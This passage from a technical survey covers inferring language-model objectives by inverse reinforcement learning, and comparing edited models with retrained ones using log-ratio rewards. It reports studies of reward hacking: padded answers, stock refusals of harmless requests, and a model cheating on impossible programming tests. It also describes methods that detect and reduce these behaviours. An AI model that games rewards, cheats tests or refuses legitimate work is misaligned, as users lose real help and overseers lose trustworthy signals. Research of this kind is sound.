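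*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest precedent for the inference and comparison steps. The researchers inferred the costs that language models implicitly assign to different diagnostic errors, before and after instructing the models to adopt specified costs. Comparing the two estimates with the specified costs shows whether a model moved towards the target, reached it, overshot it or moved away from it. The models had trouble adopting the specified costs. The intervention was a prompt and did not edit the models' internals.

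Yamin and colleagues also test whether the inferred change in costs accounts for the change in results. They calculate how much the losses would have fallen if nothing but the costs had changed, and compare this with the actual fall. The same test could be used on an edited agent. If the edit changed the agent's goal and left its planning intact, the recovered reward should be enough to predict how much return the agent gains under the target reward.

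*Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023) makes a similar before-and-after comparison, but infers the environment instead of the reward. Its methods use further training to make an agent forget one of the environments it learned in. The paper then uses a genetic algorithm to search for the layout that best explains the agent's behaviour there, and calculates how much of that layout matches the real one. If the agent has forgotten the environment, its behaviour should no longer reveal the layout.

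There is also evidence that inference can recover a goal that researchers deliberately put into a model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) installed a utility function in an open model at two known levels of risk aversion, then accurately recovered both levels from choices between options the model had not seen in training. The framework also lets researchers check, before estimating anything, whether the choices are consistent enough for a utility function to make sense, for example whether they are transitive.

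The maze network studied by Mini and colleagues would be a good subject for a first complete run. Its mazes are small enough to compute STARC exactly, and researchers can read its action probabilities at every open square and already know which edit redirects it. They would still need to choose a target square, retrain several copies of the network to go there, and record how all the agents behave in mazes where that square, the cheese and the top-right corner lie in different directions.

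## Applying the comparison to language models

A language model fits the same framework as a maze agent if we treat the prompt as the state and the whole reply as one action. Bou and colleagues set up their inference this way. Each run lasts one step, so there is no next state to predict and no discount factor to choose.

The behavioural model changes slightly for language models, because developers who train them on human feedback usually maximise a reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, typically the same model before this stage of training. The penalty keeps replies varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward is reliable.

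### The log-ratio reward

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trained model gives reply y to prompt x, let π₀(y|x) be the same probability for the reference model, and let β be the strength of the penalty. For each prompt, the trained model's probabilities maximise

Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

This is the soft-optimal agent's problem with a log-ratio in place of a log-probability, so at the maximum the bracket again has the same value for every reply. Calling that value c(x) and rearranging gives

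r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + c(x)

The reward is the scaled log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this result to train models on comparisons between replies without a separate reward model. It also shows that adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change which model is optimal. When every run lasts one step, potential shaping reduces to adding this constant. Calculating the constant would require a sum over every possible reply.

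Suppose one user asks for an opinion on a weak poem, and another asks for an opinion on a budget with a mistake in it. Each request has only two possible replies, one candid and one flattering. The reference model gives each reply half the time, and β is 1.

| Prompt | Reply | Reward | Trained model's probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | Candid | 2 | 88.1% | 0.57 |
| Poem | Flattering | 0 | 11.9% | −1.43 |
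| Budget | Candid | 10 | 73.1% | 0.38 |
| Budget | Flattering | 9 | 26.9% | −0.62 |

Within each prompt, the difference in log-ratio equals the difference in reward, which is 2 for the poem and 1 for the budget. This does not hold between prompts, where the candid reply about the poem has the highest log-ratio although its reward is 8 lower than that of the candid reply about the budget. The missing constants are 1.43 for the poem and 9.62 for the budget, and they cannot be inferred from the model's behaviour.

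If we correlate the rewards with the log-ratios across all four rows, the correlation is 0.37 and the Pearson distance is 0.56, even though both columns represent the same objective. If we first subtract each prompt's average from both columns, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0.

### Reward along a reply

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so we can treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Each step adds that token to the text, so the dynamics are known exactly and only the reward is missing, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*.

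Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the log-ratio for a single token:

β log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

When the token scores are added up over a reply, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt, as in the whole-reply result. The scores of individual tokens are less informative, because shaping can move reward between tokens. Suppose the candid reply about the poem starts with "Honestly", the flattering one starts with "Lovely", and the first word determines the rest. Even if the reward comes only at the end, the whole log-ratio falls on the first word, so someone reading the token scores might wrongly conclude that the model's objective rewards the word "Honestly" itself.

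The same paper shows that every language model is soft-optimal for some token reward. So, as in the maze, a reward that fits the model's behaviour perfectly is not evidence that the model has a goal.

Some uses need rewards for each step. In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) infer token rewards from recorded solutions to mathematics and coding problems, then use them to train models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Maximum-entropy IRL would require a sum over all possible replies, which is impossible to compute at this scale, so they estimate it by sampling from a policy trained alongside the reward and reweighting the samples. Whole-reply scores are usually enough for comparing an edited model with a retrained one, except when the model uses tools, because it doesn't choose the tools' outputs.

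### Recovering a training objective

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of IRL on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to avoid toxic text, then looked for a reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a clear margin. They wanted near-perfect demonstrations and used 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic sentences. On 500 other sentences, the recovered rewards classified toxicity correctly 84.2% of the time for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger.

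Those figures measure agreement with the toxicity labels, not with the original training reward. The recovered rewards classified slightly better than the original, so they can't have been identical to it. Eight rewards from different stages of one run all classified well, but the scores they gave to toxic and non-toxic sentences varied widely from one reward to another.

Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.7% after training on the original reward, and to 6.2% after training on the recovered one. The larger model is a weaker test, because even the original reward only reduced the probability from 23.7% to 22.2%.

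In a 2025 follow-up, the same group (Bou and colleagues) used models of up to 8 billion parameters and inferred a distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They compared replies of about 20 tokens from models before and after training. When they trained a model on the average reward from the first round of data, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive, off-topic or broken text. Training on the better-determined rewards from later rounds didn't have this effect. A helpfulness objective was harder to recover than toxicity avoidance, and the inferred reward chose the trained model's reply in only about 73% of pairs.

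Their uncertainty estimates also rose with distance from the training text, with a correlation of 0.989. This is less impressive than it sounds because their reward is a weighted sum of features, so unusual feature values automatically magnify any uncertainty in the weights.

### Finding and repairing reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring highly on a reward without doing what its designers wanted, for example by padding answers because the reward favours length. *IR³*, published in February 2026, infers a reward from a trained model and uses it to find and reduce reward hacking.

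Its inference method, contrastive IRL, needs only samples from the model before and after training. For each prompt, it mixes one reply from the trained model with four from the earlier model, and a reward network learns to pick out the trained model's reply. If the scores are R₀ to R₄, the network's probability for reply i is

exp(Rᵢ) / Σ exp(Rⱼ)

If the trained model's reply scores 2 and the others score 0, the formula gives the trained model's reply a probability of 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. By Bayes' rule, the best possible score is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the reply, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in the formula, so the method never has to calculate it.

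A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of active features, then splits each reward into a sum of contributions from these features. Researchers supply 100 to 500 known examples of hacking. The method flags a feature if it raises the reward on these examples by at least two standard deviations more than usual. It flagged 22 features for excessive length, including repetition and needless caveats, and 19 for excessive caution, including stock refusals.

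The paper tests four repairs:

- Train the model further on the reward without the flagged features.
- Subtract a penalty for the flagged features as well.
- Set a limit on how much the flagged features may contribute.
- Sample several replies, keep the one that scores best after the penalty, and train the model to imitate it.

The penalty gave the best results on most measures. The middle column gives the best result on each measure from the existing methods tested.

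| Measure | Before repair | Best existing method | IR³ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the training reward and a more reliable one | 1.86 | 1.08 | 0.41 |
| Replies that were both longer and worse | 42% | 32% | 16% |
| Harmless requests refused | 23.4% | 14.5% | 8.2% |
| Harmful requests refused | 89.8% | 90.5% | 91.2% |

These are large improvements in behaviour, but the paper doesn't infer a second reward from the repaired model to see whether its objective changed. The repairs also involve further training, so the result isn't an edited model in the sense used here. Because the method starts from known examples, it may miss kinds of hacking that nobody has thought of.

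*IR³* reports ordinary correlations with the known rewards, including rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, and agreement on 84% to 88% of pairs. It doesn't use EPIC, DARD, STARC or any other shaping-invariant distance. The paper proves that its method leaves a free constant for each prompt. These constants affect correlations calculated across prompts, but not comparisons between two replies to the same prompt.

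### Fitting a short list of values

Another approach specifies in advance which goals the reward might include, rather than leaving it open-ended. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of polite speech that psychologists developed for people. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake that deserves between one and five stars, and the language model chooses one of eight descriptions, such as "not amazing". From these choices, the researchers infer how much weight the language model gives to being informative, being kind, and appearing to have a particular balance of the two.

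The tested models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and newer ones have since replaced them. Scores ran from 0, for wanting to seem purely kind, to 1, for wanting to seem purely informative. A small reasoning budget raised the score by 0.23, and a medium budget raised it by 0.21. Instructions to be kind or informative shifted the models' scores in the expected direction, but further than the same instructions shifted people's.

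Two open models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, were also tracked through training with two feedback datasets and two algorithms. Their weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model had a more lasting effect than the dataset or algorithm, which is a good reason to make the edited and retrained models from the same starting model.

This method suits an edited model if the target is one of the listed values. Every model chooses from the same eight phrases, so the constants cancel and fluency hardly matters. But the fit can't detect a goal that isn't on the list.

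### What is harder for an edited model

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ replies of 20 tokens, so researchers can't check every reply that might matter, even though they can calculate the log-ratio of any reply they write. Learning a reward network from samples also takes a lot of data. The rank correlation in *IR³* rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of replies to 0.89 with 50,000, then stopped improving.

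Choosing a reference model is more awkward, because an edit doesn't maximise a reward minus a penalty for departing from one. If the reference is the unedited model, which is the natural choice, the log-ratio describes only what the edit changed. Suppose earlier training raised the log-odds of flattery over candour by 2, and the edit lowers them by 1. The edited model then favours candour by 1 relative to the unedited model, but still favours flattery by 1 relative to the model from before the earlier training. Both results are correct, but researchers who want to know whether the old goal survives need the second.

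Steering can also damage fluency, which can look like a preference in the log-ratio. If an edit makes every token of ordinary text 5% less likely, the log-ratio falls by 5.1 for a reply of 100 tokens but only by 1.0 for one of 20. With β = 1, the model appears to prefer the short reply by 4.1, twice its preference for candour about the poem. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing replies of similar length, and measure it by applying a random edit of the same size.

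Gentler edits also help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, from October 2026, steers a 27-billion-parameter model away from cheating on programming tests. Adding one steering vector to its activations reduced cheating on impossible tasks from 27% to 0%, while success on ordinary tasks rose from 75% to 82%. Changing activations only when they passed a threshold reduced cheating to 3% or less, with smaller disturbances. These results suggest that the edits did little damage.

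### Comparing the edited and retrained models

Researchers can compare the two models without training a reward network if they have access to the probabilities:

1. Choose prompts where the old goal and the target favour different replies.
2. For each prompt, collect replies from the unedited, edited and retrained models, and add some written by hand.
3. Calculate the log-probability of every reply under the edited model, the retrained model and one shared reference model.
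4. Subtract the reference's log-probability from each of the other two, then subtract each prompt's average.
5. Correlate the two sets of results across all prompts, and convert the correlation to a Pearson distance.

The value of β does not affect the distance because it only changes the scale. Subtracting the average for each prompt is equivalent to Value-Adjusted Levelling when runs last one step, so the result is a STARC distance restricted to the chosen replies.

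Averaging a separate correlation for each prompt instead would add noise, because prompts where the models have almost no preference would count as much as the others.

A single garbled reply can largely determine the distance. Suppose the retrained model's log-ratios for a candid, a flattering and a garbled reply are 1, −1 and 0, and the edited model's are 1, −1 and 6. The distance is 0.60 with the garbled reply and 0 without it. Reporting both distances is useful because the edited model may have the right preference among sensible replies and still produce too much nonsense to be useful. Before the distance is calculated, someone who doesn't know which model wrote each reply should decide which ones are garbled.

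If researchers can score the replies with the target reward, they can use the same steps to compare each model with it. The unedited model is a useful control only if the reference is an earlier model, because a model used as its own reference has a log-ratio of 0 for every reply. With an earlier reference, the edited and retrained models also share everything else the unedited model had learned, which raises their correlation. The edited model should therefore be clearly closer to the retrained model than the unedited model is.
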